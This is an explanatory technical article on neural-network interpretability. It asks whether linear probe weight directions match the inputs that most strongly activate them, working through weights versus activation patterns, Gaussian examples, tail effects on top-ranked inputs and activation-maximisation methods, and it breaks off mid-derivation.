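# Whether linear probe directions match the inputs that maximally activate neural features

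## What are a probe direction and a maximally activating input, and what would it mean for them to match?

Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Two of their standard tools describe features of the input, such as the presence of a car. A linear probe describes a feature as a direction, given by the weights that best predict the feature from the network's internal activity. A maximally activating input describes it by example, as the image or text that most strongly activates some part of the network. Researchers often check a probe by looking at the images that score highest on it. If those images show the concept, they conclude that the probe has found it. This inference assumes that the two descriptions match, and "match" can mean several things.

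In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear probes for 148 concepts, including "car", on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each concept, they recorded a late layer's output on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, then fitted a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. On new images, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. For "car", they then ranked 100 test images of cars by how closely the layer's output aligned with the probe's weights. The top images were street scenes with a good deal of road, vegetation and building around the cars. For a different probe, fitted using outlines that marked where the car was in each image, the top images showed shiny car parts instead. Because every ranked image contained a car, the rankings show which car images align best with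 each direction, but not whether images without cars would align better.

### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

Each layer of a network turns an input x into a list of numbers, the activation vector h(x). In the layer that the car probe takes as input, the list has 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid over the image, a little over 100,000 in all. A neuron is one entry in the list. Geometrically, h(x) is an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, treats single neurons as the axes of this space and combinations of neurons as its other directions.

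Features sometimes lie along the axes of single neurons. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports single units that respond to trees in networks that were never taught the concept "tree". But *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which would make it a poor car detector. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to exactly one feature monosemantic. (By a feature they mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, though they note that the field has no agreed definition.) They attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a layer that stores more features than it has neurons must use directions that are not all perpendicular, so one neuron takes part in many features.

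On this view an activation vector is a sum:

h = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + z₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, which is zero for most features on most inputs. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses this form for the activations of models that handle both images and text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns such a sum from activations alone, without labels. Its encoder estimates the strengths z, and its decoder holds the directions φ and adds them together, weighted by z. A direction can correspond to a concept a person would name. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives the example of separate directions for horse-like, car-like and cat-like images, none of which has to be a neuron.

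### How a probe gets its direction

A linear probe computes one number from an activation vector, its score:

score(x) = w · h(x) + b

The dot product w · h multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results. The constant b sets the cut-off, so a score above zero means "car". The weight vector w is the probe direction, along which the score rises fastest.

Probes of this kind go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a probe to each of a series of layers in an image network without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, which shows how much more easily a linear classifier can read the image's class from the deeper layers. They needed only the probes' error for this comparison, not the direction of w.

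There are several recipes for w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels come out as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The simplest recipe needs no optimisation at all. Average the activation vectors of the inputs with the concept, average those of the inputs without it, and subtract:

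w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The cut-off then goes halfway between the scores of the two averages. This difference of class means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression uses every example and can separate the groups better when their centres are a poor guide (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference of means to trace how a language model builds up a concept, on the grounds that this direction has more causal influence on the model's output. It uses a version corrected for the spread of the activations only to measure accuracy.

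So one concept can have more than one probe direction, and the differences can be large. With 100 training images and about 100,000 dimensions, many boundaries separate the training set perfectly, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then has no finite solution. The weights keep growing, so only their direction is meaningful, and that direction depends partly on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent moves towards the support vector machine's solution, while Adam, a popular alternative, reaches a noticeably different direction.

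The usual measure of such differences is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares two directions in a language model, one hand-picked and the other a difference of class means. Both separate fake from real with an AUROC of about 1 (AUROC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random one without it). Yet their cosine is only 0.11, an angle of about 83 degrees, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions in that 2,304-dimensional space. The direction also depends on the training data. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.20 between probes for an object's orientation that were trained on two different sets of images. Asking whether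 "the car direction" matches anything therefore means asking about one particular w, produced by one recipe and one dataset.

### What a maximally activating input is

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) tried to work out what a unit deep inside a network computes by finding the input that activates it most. The easy way is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activation. The other way, which they named activation maximisation, is to synthesise an image by optimisation, holding its overall magnitude fixed so that the activation cannot rise merely because the pixel values grow.

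They noticed that the input that most activates a first-layer unit can be found without a search. Such a unit applies its weights w directly to the pixels x, so its activation rises with w · x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. With the length of x fixed, this product is largest when the angle is zero. The best input is therefore a positive multiple of the weights, and an image of the weights also shows that input.

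A probe on a deep layer also computes a dot product, but an experimenter can choose only the input x, not the activation vector h(x). The network computes h(x) through many nonlinear steps, and the resulting vectors fill only part of the activation space, so there may be no input whose activation vector points along w. The strongest input only has the largest dot product with w among the activation vectors the network can produce or, in a dataset search, among those produced by the dataset's inputs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that any given dataset may lack many informative images that would excite a unit.

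Nothing in the definition restricts it to neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search for a neuron's top image as

x′ = the image x in the dataset with the largest h(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, and then put an arbitrary direction v in place of eᵢ. A probe direction has top images in just this sense (the constant b shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking alone). So does an SAE feature, if one ranks inputs by the encoder's output. So does a random direction, and here the authors got a surprise. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs, the top images for random directions had as much in common with one another as the top images for neurons.

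*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) disputes the conclusion that individual neurons are no more interpretable than other directions. It compares the best single units with the best detectors for the same concepts after a random rotation of the axes, and the single units fit most concepts better. In some cases, the top image patches for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its fit to the concept over the whole dataset was lower. A direction can therefore have consistent top images without being a good detector, which is a reason for caution when interpreting a probe's top images.

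### Content, geometry and identity

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) combined the two methods. They called a direction for a human-named concept a concept activation vector (CAV), and checked their CAVs by looking at the inputs that scored highest on them. Pinstripes came first when they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", as did women wearing neckties when they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women". They also synthesised images to strongly activate CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the results reflected the concepts.

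They define a CAV as "simply a vector in the direction of the values" that the concept's examples produce, but they obtain it by training a linear classifier and taking the vector perpendicular to its boundary. This assumes that the two vectors are the same, and in general they are not. The first points toward the concept's examples, and the second points in the direction that best separates them from everything else. Looking at pictures of corgis can't show whether the two coincide, because that depends on geometry.

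A match could mean three things. A content match means that the maximally activating inputs show the concept named by the probe's label. A geometric match means that the activation vectors h(x) of those inputs have a high cosine similarity with w. An identity match means that w has the same direction and the same maximally activating inputs as some neuron or SAE feature.

High accuracy does not guarantee a content match. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing its concept, then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although these second probes were trained without any true examples of the concept, they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between their probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much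 of what an ordinary probe has learned to detect must therefore be things that often appear with the concept, such as roads with cars.

A probe and its top input can also match perfectly in content but poorly in direction. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the first responding to cars and road surface and the second only to road surface. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) isolates the car signal. An empty road might give h = (2, 2) and score 0, while the same road with a car might give h = (3, 2) and score 1. The probe is right both times, and its top image shows a car. But the cosine between (3, 2) and (1, −1) is only 0.20, an angle of nearly 79 degrees. The weights have to cancel the road signal, so they differ from the activation pattern, which is the direction in which activations move when the score rises.

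In the ResNet50 layer used for the car probe, no activation vector can point in exactly the same direction as w if w has negative entries, because the network sets negative activations to zero there. If negative weights make up half of the squared length of w, no image can produce an activation vector whose cosine with w is above 0.71. An image can also match w geometrically without showing what the probe's label describes. For example, if a probe labelled "car" has actually learned "road", the activation vector of an empty road may lie close to w.

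Checking whether a probe direction is identical to the direction of a neuron or SAE feature requires separate tests. Gurnee and colleagues restrict a probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, and measure how well it still detects the feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) measures the cosine between a trained probe direction and the nearest direction that a small group of SAE decoder directions can form. Shared top images are weaker evidence than either test because they include only the highest-scoring inputs. A car neuron and a car probe could have the same ten top images but disagree about thousands of images with middling scores. Even an exact match doesn't show that the probe's label is right, since a "car" probe may have the same direction as an SAE feature for roads.

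Even when a probe direction matches a neuron exactly, and so has the same top image, the activation vector of that image can point in a quite different direction. Suppose the probe direction w is the axis of one neuron, and the neuron's top image gives it an activation of 10. The same image will also excite other neurons, say 2,000 of them at 0.5 each. The activation vector then has length √(100 + 500), or about 24.5, so its cosine with w is 10/24.5, or about 0.41, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees.

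## Why can an accurate probe point away from the activations it scores highest?

In the two-neuron layer with cars and road surface, the probe's weight vector was 79 degrees from the activation vector of its highest-scoring image, because the probe needed a negative weight to cancel the road signal. Something similar happens in any layer whose neurons vary together for reasons unrelated to the concept. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, a short calculation gives the angle. There is also a statistical effect on which inputs rank highest, so a probe can be right about nearly every input and still give its highest scores to inputs without the concept.

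### The best probe for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the activation vectors of inputs with the concept form a Gaussian cloud around their mean μ⁺, and those of inputs without it form a cloud of the same shape around their mean μ⁻. The covariance matrix S describes this shape. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one neuron within a class, and each other entry measures how much two neurons vary together. With two neurons, one can draw S as an ellipse that is longest in the direction where activations vary most.

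The ideal score for telling the classes apart is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an activation vector h is in one cloud than in the other. For two Gaussians with the same S, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is linear:

log ratio = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ S⁻¹ h + constant

A linear probe with weights w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) therefore ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. No other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out. With enough data from two such classes, logistic regression arrives at the same direction. (If the clouds have different shapes, the quadratic terms remain and the best score is no longer linear.)

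Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the difference of class means in directions where activations vary widely and stretches it in directions where they hardly vary. So w gives more weight to low-variance directions, even ones in which the two means are close together.

Now take the inputs of one class, with mean μ, and keep only those whose score w · h, leaving out the constant b, equals some value t. Within the class, the score has variance wᵀSw, and the covariances of the individual neurons with the score form the vector Sw. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of one given the other follows a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Applying this to each neuron gives the average activation vector at score t:

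E[h | score = t] = μ + S w (t − w · μ) / (wᵀSw)

The fraction is a scalar, so as t rises, the expected activation moves away from the class mean in the direction Sw, the activation pattern, rather than w. The best probe has w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which gives Sw = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Its high-scoring activations therefore move along the difference of class means, which may be quite different from the direction of w.

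The two directions coincide only if w is an eigenvector of S, a vector that S stretches or shrinks without turning. If the cloud is isotropic (equally wide in every direction), every w is an eigenvector. Otherwise, w must lie along one of the ellipse's axes. The directions can differ even if the neurons are uncorrelated. For example, if two such neurons have variances of 4 and 1, a probe with weights (1, 1) has the pattern (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away.

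### A worked example from neuroscience

The distinction between weights and patterns became prominent in brain research. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers to tell two experimental conditions apart from recordings at many locations, and they often take a large weight as evidence that a location is involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this inference can be badly wrong. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

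Their main example has two recording channels, which here can stand for two neurons. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first neuron's average activation depends on the class. Within each class, the first neuron has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30:

S = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

On its own, the second neuron is useless for predicting the class label. Its correlation with the label is 0.04 in the sample that Haufe and colleagues plotted, compared with 0.83 for the first neuron. Yet the best probe gives the second neuron twice as much weight as the first. The probe's weights are the inverse of S, [[0.15, 0.30], [0.30, 1.02]] / 0.063, multiplied by the difference of means, (3, 0). This gives about (7.1, 14.3), which is proportional to (1, 2).

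The negative covariance explains the large weight. When noise pushes the first neuron up, it usually pushes the second one down, so adding twice the second neuron's activation removes much of the noise. The variance falls from 1.02 for the first neuron alone to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 for the combined score, and the gap between the class means is still 3. With a cut-off at zero, the first neuron alone would classify about 93% of inputs correctly, and the combined score about 99%.

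Multiplying S by the weights (1, 2) gives the pattern, (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which points along (1, 0). The angle between the weights and the pattern is about 63 degrees.

Consider next an input with the concept whose score is two standard deviations above the average for its class. With w = (1, 2), that average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is √0.42, or about 0.65, so the score is about 2.8. The formula gives the expected activation vector as

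(1.5, 0) + (0.42, 0) × 1.30 / 0.42 = (2.8, 0)

High-scoring inputs therefore have, on average, zero activation on the second neuron, even though it has twice the first neuron's weight. About two thirds of inputs with this score have activation vectors between 53 and 70 degrees from w. The vector with the same score that points exactly along w is (0.56, 1.12), and activations near it are about 65 times rarer in this class than activations near (2.8, 0).

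Haufe and colleagues add that a weight can have the opposite sign to the concept's effect on that neuron. Suppose a concept raises one neuron by 1 and another by 0.5, and that within each class both neurons have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The best probe's weights are then proportional to (0.55, −0.40). The second neuron would on average be more active than usual in the highest-scoring inputs, although someone reading the weights would conclude that the concept suppresses it.

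The noise determines the direction of the weights more than the concept does. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor, an unrelated source of variation, along (1, 1). To cancel the distractor, the weights must be perpendicular to it, so they point along (1, −1). If the distractor lay along (3, 1) instead, the weights would point along (1, −3), about 72 degrees from the unchanged signal. Changing the signal but not the distractor alters only the length or sign of the weights. With isotropic noise and no distractor, there is nothing to cancel, so the weights point along the signal.

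### Which activation vectors count as possible?

No activation vector has the highest score unless we limit which vectors are allowed, because doubling any vector with a positive score doubles the score. If we allow all vectors of a given length, the highest-scoring h points along w, just as the best input for a first-layer unit is a multiple of the unit's weights.

Suppose instead that h must stay within r standard deviations of the class mean μ, where the standard deviation in each direction is that of the data. The allowed vectors then fill an ellipsoid with the shape of S. To find the best one, write h = μ + S^½u, where S^½ is the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself. This turns the ellipsoid into a ball in which u has length at most r. The score becomes w · μ + (S^½w) · u, which is largest when u points along S^½w. Translating back gives

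h = μ + r S w / √(wᵀSw)

so the best activation vector lies along Sw. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, r = 2 gives (2.8, 0), the same point as the average activation vector at that score.

The constraint matters a lot in practice. The point (2.8, 0) is a step of length 1.3 from the class mean at (1.5, 0). A step of the same length along w reaches (2.1, 1.2), which scores 4.4 instead of 2.8. But that point is 5.4 standard deviations from the class mean, and activations near it are about 250,000 times rarer than activations near (2.8, 0). Searching a dataset for the top images is roughly like applying the ellipsoid constraint, since every candidate is a real image. Maximizing the score with only the activation vector's length fixed gives the direction of the probe's weights and reveals nothing about the data.

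The two most common ways to build a probe differ by a similar choice of constraint. Sadeghi and Becker note that, among directions of length 1, the difference of class means gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores. The covariance-adjusted direction gives the largest gap relative to the spread of scores within a class. In the two-neuron example, the difference of means gives a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.01, a ratio of about 3. Scaled to length 1, the adjusted direction gives a smaller gap of 1.34, but its standard deviation is 0.29, so the ratio is 4.6.

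Using the difference of means as the probe reduces the mismatch here but doesn't eliminate it. The formula for the expected activation vector holds for any w, including w = (1, 0), and S times (1, 0) is (1.02, −0.30). On average, this probe's high-scoring activations therefore differ from the class mean in a direction 16 degrees away from the probe's weights. In a layer with a few very noisy directions, that angle could be much larger, with the activations shifted towards the noisy directions.

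All of these angles describe displacement from a class mean, but the cosine between w and the raw activation vector h also depends on where zero is. Suppose every input activated the second neuron in the example by 10 more. The covariance, the best weights and the ranking of inputs would stay the same, but the average activation vector at the same point in the ranking would now be (2.8, 10), only 11 degrees from w. This apparent match would come entirely from the added constant. Subtracting the dataset's average activation vector before measuring angles avoids this problem.

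### How large is the angle in practice?

The activation pattern does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Haufe and colleagues also obtain it by using least-squares linear regression to predict each neuron's activation from the score. The slopes are the covariance matrix of the activations times w, divided by the variance of the score. This covariance is computed over both classes together, but for the best probe it gives the same direction as using S, because the gap between the classes only adds a multiple of μ⁺ − μ⁻. In neuroscience terms, the regression turns a decoder, which predicts a label from activations, into an encoder, which predicts activations from the label. Almost all probes of artificial networks are decoders, according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021).

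Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from an 8-by-8 grid to measure how much weights differ from patterns when there are more than two channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor that partly overlapped with it made up 60%, and random noise made up the rest. They trained logistic regression on 100 such datasets, each with 1,000 samples. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Two kinds of penalty raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. Patterns calculated from the same classifiers had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers also put large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor, consistently enough that a significance test would have found those weights significant.

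The penalties helped in this simulation, but Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on them to make weights interpretable. For instance, a penalty that sets most weights to zero can leave a probe that uses only a few neurons to detect a signal spread over many. The pattern is also only as good as the probe, because any noise left in the scores appears in the pattern too. And if two concepts often occur together, the pattern for one includes neurons that respond to the other. The pattern for a car probe trained on street scenes, for example, would include some neurons that respond to roads.

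In language models, the angles are about as large as in the two-neuron example or larger. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models reason step by step, then copied activation vectors from the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each vector by whether the copy led to the correct answer, then trained a linear probe to predict the label for each of 25 tasks at three layers in each model, 150 probes in all. At the middle of the three layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Across all three layers, the median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of class means, with a median cosine of 0.99.

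The weights also changed more with the training data than the patterns did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, but 0.99 for the patterns. This would be expected if the weights depend on details of the noise and the patterns depend mainly on the class means. However, the patterns summarise how activations change over the whole range of scores, so the highest-scoring activations could behave differently.

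Sadeghi and Becker compared detecting a concept with steering towards it, and found similar angles for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B. They had fewer examples than neurons, so the estimated S had no inverse, and they replaced it with S + λI, which adds λ to every neuron's variance. The probe is strongly adjusted when λ is small and matches the difference of means when λ is large. Detection was best, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, when λ was roughly the average variance of a neuron. With λ at that level, the cosine between the probe and the difference of means was between 0.25 and 0.46, which is an angle of 63 to 76 degrees.

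As λ shrinks towards zero in this setting, the probe approaches the part of the difference of means that lies outside all the variation within the training classes. Training activations of the same class do not vary along this direction, so they all get the same score, and the probe separates the training data perfectly. The ResNet50 probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use 100 images and about 100,000 dimensions, which allows many such directions.

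Neurons in an image network seem to work like probes, since each also applies weights to the outputs of an earlier layer. For every neuron in VGG16, an image classifier, Kindermans and colleagues compared two estimates of the signal it detects, one along the neuron's weights and one along a direction learned from data. They subtracted each estimate from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from what remained. The model predicted less well after they subtracted the learned direction. They conclude that the weights mostly serve to cancel distractors. Other researchers have since used patterns instead of probe weights to build concept activation vectors.

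### Objections

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, divided them at random into two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to one. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that carried it, from 2 to all 38. Because they had added the signal themselves, they knew which channels should receive large weights.

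Channels without any signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many channels. False positives appeared mainly when the signal was weak. The average cosine between the weights of a support vector machine and the true signal was 0.66 when every time point on every channel counted separately. It rose to 0.84 when they averaged over time within each channel. (They call the measure cosine distance, but treat higher values as more similar.)

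So weights are often a fair guide to which channels matter, but that doesn't mean they match the pattern in direction. A cosine of 0.66 is still an angle of 49 degrees. The figure of 0.84 comes from absolute weights, which don't distinguish a negative weight that cancels noise from a positive one that detects the signal. More importantly, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they did not vary how strongly the channels were correlated with one another, and these correlations are what turn w away from the pattern.

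A stronger signal may have helped partly because the classifier was a support vector machine. When a support vector machine can separate the classes perfectly, its weights point along the line between the nearest points of the two groups (strictly, of the smallest convex shapes that contain them). If the groups are far apart compared with their width, this line is close to the line between their means. In the formula w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), however, moving the class means further apart along the same line makes w longer but does not change its direction. The benefit of a stronger signal therefore need not carry over to a probe that adjusts fully for the covariance.

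*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticizes the pattern on the grounds that calculating it from a classifier's weights hides the fact that it depends on them only through the classifier's predictions. Two probes with different weights but identical scores on the data have the same pattern. This can easily happen when there are more neurons than examples, because a probe can add weight in any direction in which the data do not vary. If the predictions are also nearly perfect, the pattern reveals little beyond the difference of class means, which can be calculated without a probe.

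This is a good reason not to treat the pattern as an explanation of the weights. It doesn't rule out using the pattern to predict what a probe's top inputs look like, because the ranking of inputs, like the pattern, depends on the weights only through the scores.

### Accuracy describes the bulk of the data, and the top inputs come from the tail

The geometry so far describes where high-scoring activations lie given their class, but not which class they belong to. A probe's AUROC is a poor measure of whether its highest-scoring inputs contain the concept, because it averages over all pairs of one input with the concept and one without. The top ten images out of a million barely affect that average.

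Suppose 1% of inputs contain a concept, and a probe's scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, averaging 2.33 for inputs with the concept and 0 for inputs without it. The probe's AUROC is then Φ(2.33/√2) ≈ 0.95, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In a million inputs, about 1,210 of the 10,000 with the concept score above 3.5, compared with about 230 of the 990,000 without it. So 84% of the inputs above 3.5 show the concept, and anyone looking at them would judge the probe a success.

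If the scores of inputs without the concept spread a little more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5, AUROC falls only to 0.90. But about 9,720 of those inputs now score above 3.5, and the share of inputs above that score that have the concept drops to 11%. A wider spread is plausible because "everything that is not a car" is a far more varied class than "cars".

The fall in AUROC is not the cause. If the average score of the inputs with the concept rises to 2.97, AUROC returns to 0.95, but the share recovers only to 23%:

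| Standard deviation without the concept | Average score with the concept | AUROC | Inputs above 3.5 with the concept, per million | Inputs above 3.5 without it, per million | Share with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 1,210 | 230 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.90 | 1,210 | 9,720 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 2.97 | 0.95 | 2,960 | 9,720 | 23% |

The contrast grows at higher scores. With equal standard deviations, nearly all of the ten highest-scoring inputs in a million would show the concept. With the wider spread and the original averages, fewer than one in forty would on average, so the top ten would probably include none.

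This problem is hard to see on a balanced test set. If half of the inputs contain the concept, as in many probing experiments, then even with the wider spread, about 92% of the inputs scoring above 3.5 contain it. AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is, so a high AUROC does not show whether the top-scoring inputs will contain the concept when the probe ranks a large collection in which it is rare.

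The tail may not be Gaussian either, in which case the pattern can also fail to describe the top inputs. If an activation vector is a sum of features, h = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + …, the score is the sum of each feature's strength zᵢ times w · φᵢ. Suppose the car feature has w · φ = 1 and never exceeds a strength of 3, so it adds at most 3 to the score. A feature for polished chrome has w · φ of only 0.3 and is absent from almost every image, but it reaches a strength of 20 in one carless image in 10,000. It adds 6 to the score of those images, so if nothing else contributes much, they all score higher than any image of a car.

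A linear probe for cars could score a million images, 1% of which show cars, and give its 99 highest scores to pictures of chrome without a car. These pictures would lower its AUROC by at most 0.0001. Their activation vectors would point mainly along the chrome feature, which need not be close to the direction of the probe's weights or of the difference of class means. A random test set with 1,000 carless images would have about a 90% chance of containing none of these pictures.

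## How are the inputs that most strongly drive a direction found?

An experimenter can find the inputs that score highest for a direction w by searching a dataset or by synthesising an input through optimisation. Both methods involve choices that affect which inputs rank highest, so whether the experimenter notices the chrome pictures in the last example depends on the method and these choices.

### Searching a dataset

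A dataset search runs every input through the network, computes w · h for each one, and keeps the k inputs with the highest scores. Running the network takes almost all of the compute. Once the activation vectors exist, scoring them against thousands of directions takes little more. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that synthesis uses less compute only when there are few directions to study, because each direction needs a separate optimisation.

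The size of the dataset affects how extreme the top inputs are. If scores are Gaussian, the highest-scoring of 1,000 inputs is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. The dataset's content also limits which inputs can be found. One neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which only a very large dataset would reveal. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that if two features tend to occur together in the dataset, such as a topic and the language of the text, the top examples can't show which of them the direction responds to.

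Most layers also produce several activation vectors for one input, one for each cell of an image grid or each token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The experimenter has to combine their scores into a single number. Suppose an image of a car scores 10 in one cell of a 7-by-7 grid and 0 in the other 48, while an image of an empty road scores 1 in every cell. The car image ranks first by maximum score (10 against 1), but the road image ranks first by average score (1 against 0.2). The car probe of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoids this choice by using separate weights for each cell, but the same car can then score differently on the left and right of an image.

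In text, Cardoso and colleagues found that some SAE features are active on a single token and others over long passages. Averaging activations over a document would favour features that are active over long passages, and taking the maximum would let one unusual token determine the ranking.

Finally, the inputs can be ranked by dot product or by cosine similarity. Suppose w has length 1 and the concept's feature lies exactly along it. An input with the concept at strength 2 and nothing else scores 2. Another input lacks the concept but has an unrelated feature at strength 20, whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with w. It scores 20 × 0.2 = 4, so it ranks higher by dot product but lower by cosine:

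| Input | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept at strength 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrelated feature at strength 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 6 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Concept at strength 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cosine ignores strength, so an input with a barely detectable trace of the concept ties for first place, as the last row shows. It also gives lower scores to inputs that contain the concept along with other strong features, as most photographs do. As a compromise, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, synthesise images using the dot product multiplied by the cosine raised to a power p. With p = 0 this is the ordinary dot product, and larger values of p favour activation vectors that point along the target direction. In the table's example, any p above 0.43 ranks the concept at strength 2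 above the unrelated feature.

Ranking inputs by cosine or by dot product affects whether the probe direction can be tested for a geometric match with its strongest inputs. Ranking by cosine selects the inputs whose activation vectors are closest in angle to w, so citing their high cosines as evidence of a match would be circular. The probe itself computes the dot product, and the inputs that rank highest by dot product can have activation vectors at a small or large angle to w.

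### Synthesising an image

Activation maximisation usually starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Near the current image x, let the matrix J describe how much each activation changes when each pixel changes. The gradient of the score w · h(x) with respect to the pixels is then Jᵀw, and one step of gradient ascent with step size η is

x ← x + η Jᵀw

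The network is nonlinear, so J changes from image to image and each step needs a new gradient, Jᵀw. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes this gradient without building the whole matrix J.

An experimenter can maximise a neuron at one position, the same kind of neuron at every position, or any direction w. For a classifier's output classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the class's score rather than its probability. One possible reason is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely. A car probe has no other classes, and the same image maximises both its score and its probability, but the score is still the more practical objective because the probability levels off. At a score of 10, the probability is already 0.99995, and its gradient is only about 1/22,000 of the score's gradient.

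Without further constraints, this procedure produces images full of noise and fine, repetitive patterns that strongly activate the target but don't resemble anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* traces these patterns partly to network layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions. Backpropagation through each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which builds up in the image. According to the article, the patterns are not fully understood but may be closely connected to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer.

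Optimising an image without constraints does produce a high score, but the result shows how the network behaves on inputs it would never normally receive. Most work on the method has therefore tried to keep the images closer to natural ones. One remedy is to blur the image at every step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also weakens legitimate edges. Another is to move the image slightly before computing each gradient, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions but leaves a dog's head recognisable. In one procedure, each image was padded, shifted by up to 16 pixels, rescaled by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees and shifted again by up to 8 pixels at each of 2,560 steps.

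Their other remedy was to change the coordinates in which the optimisation runs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so most of the variation between photographs is smooth. Let C be the covariance matrix of the pixels in natural images, and write x = C^½z, so that z varies equally in every direction. A gradient step on z then changes the image by

η C Jᵀw

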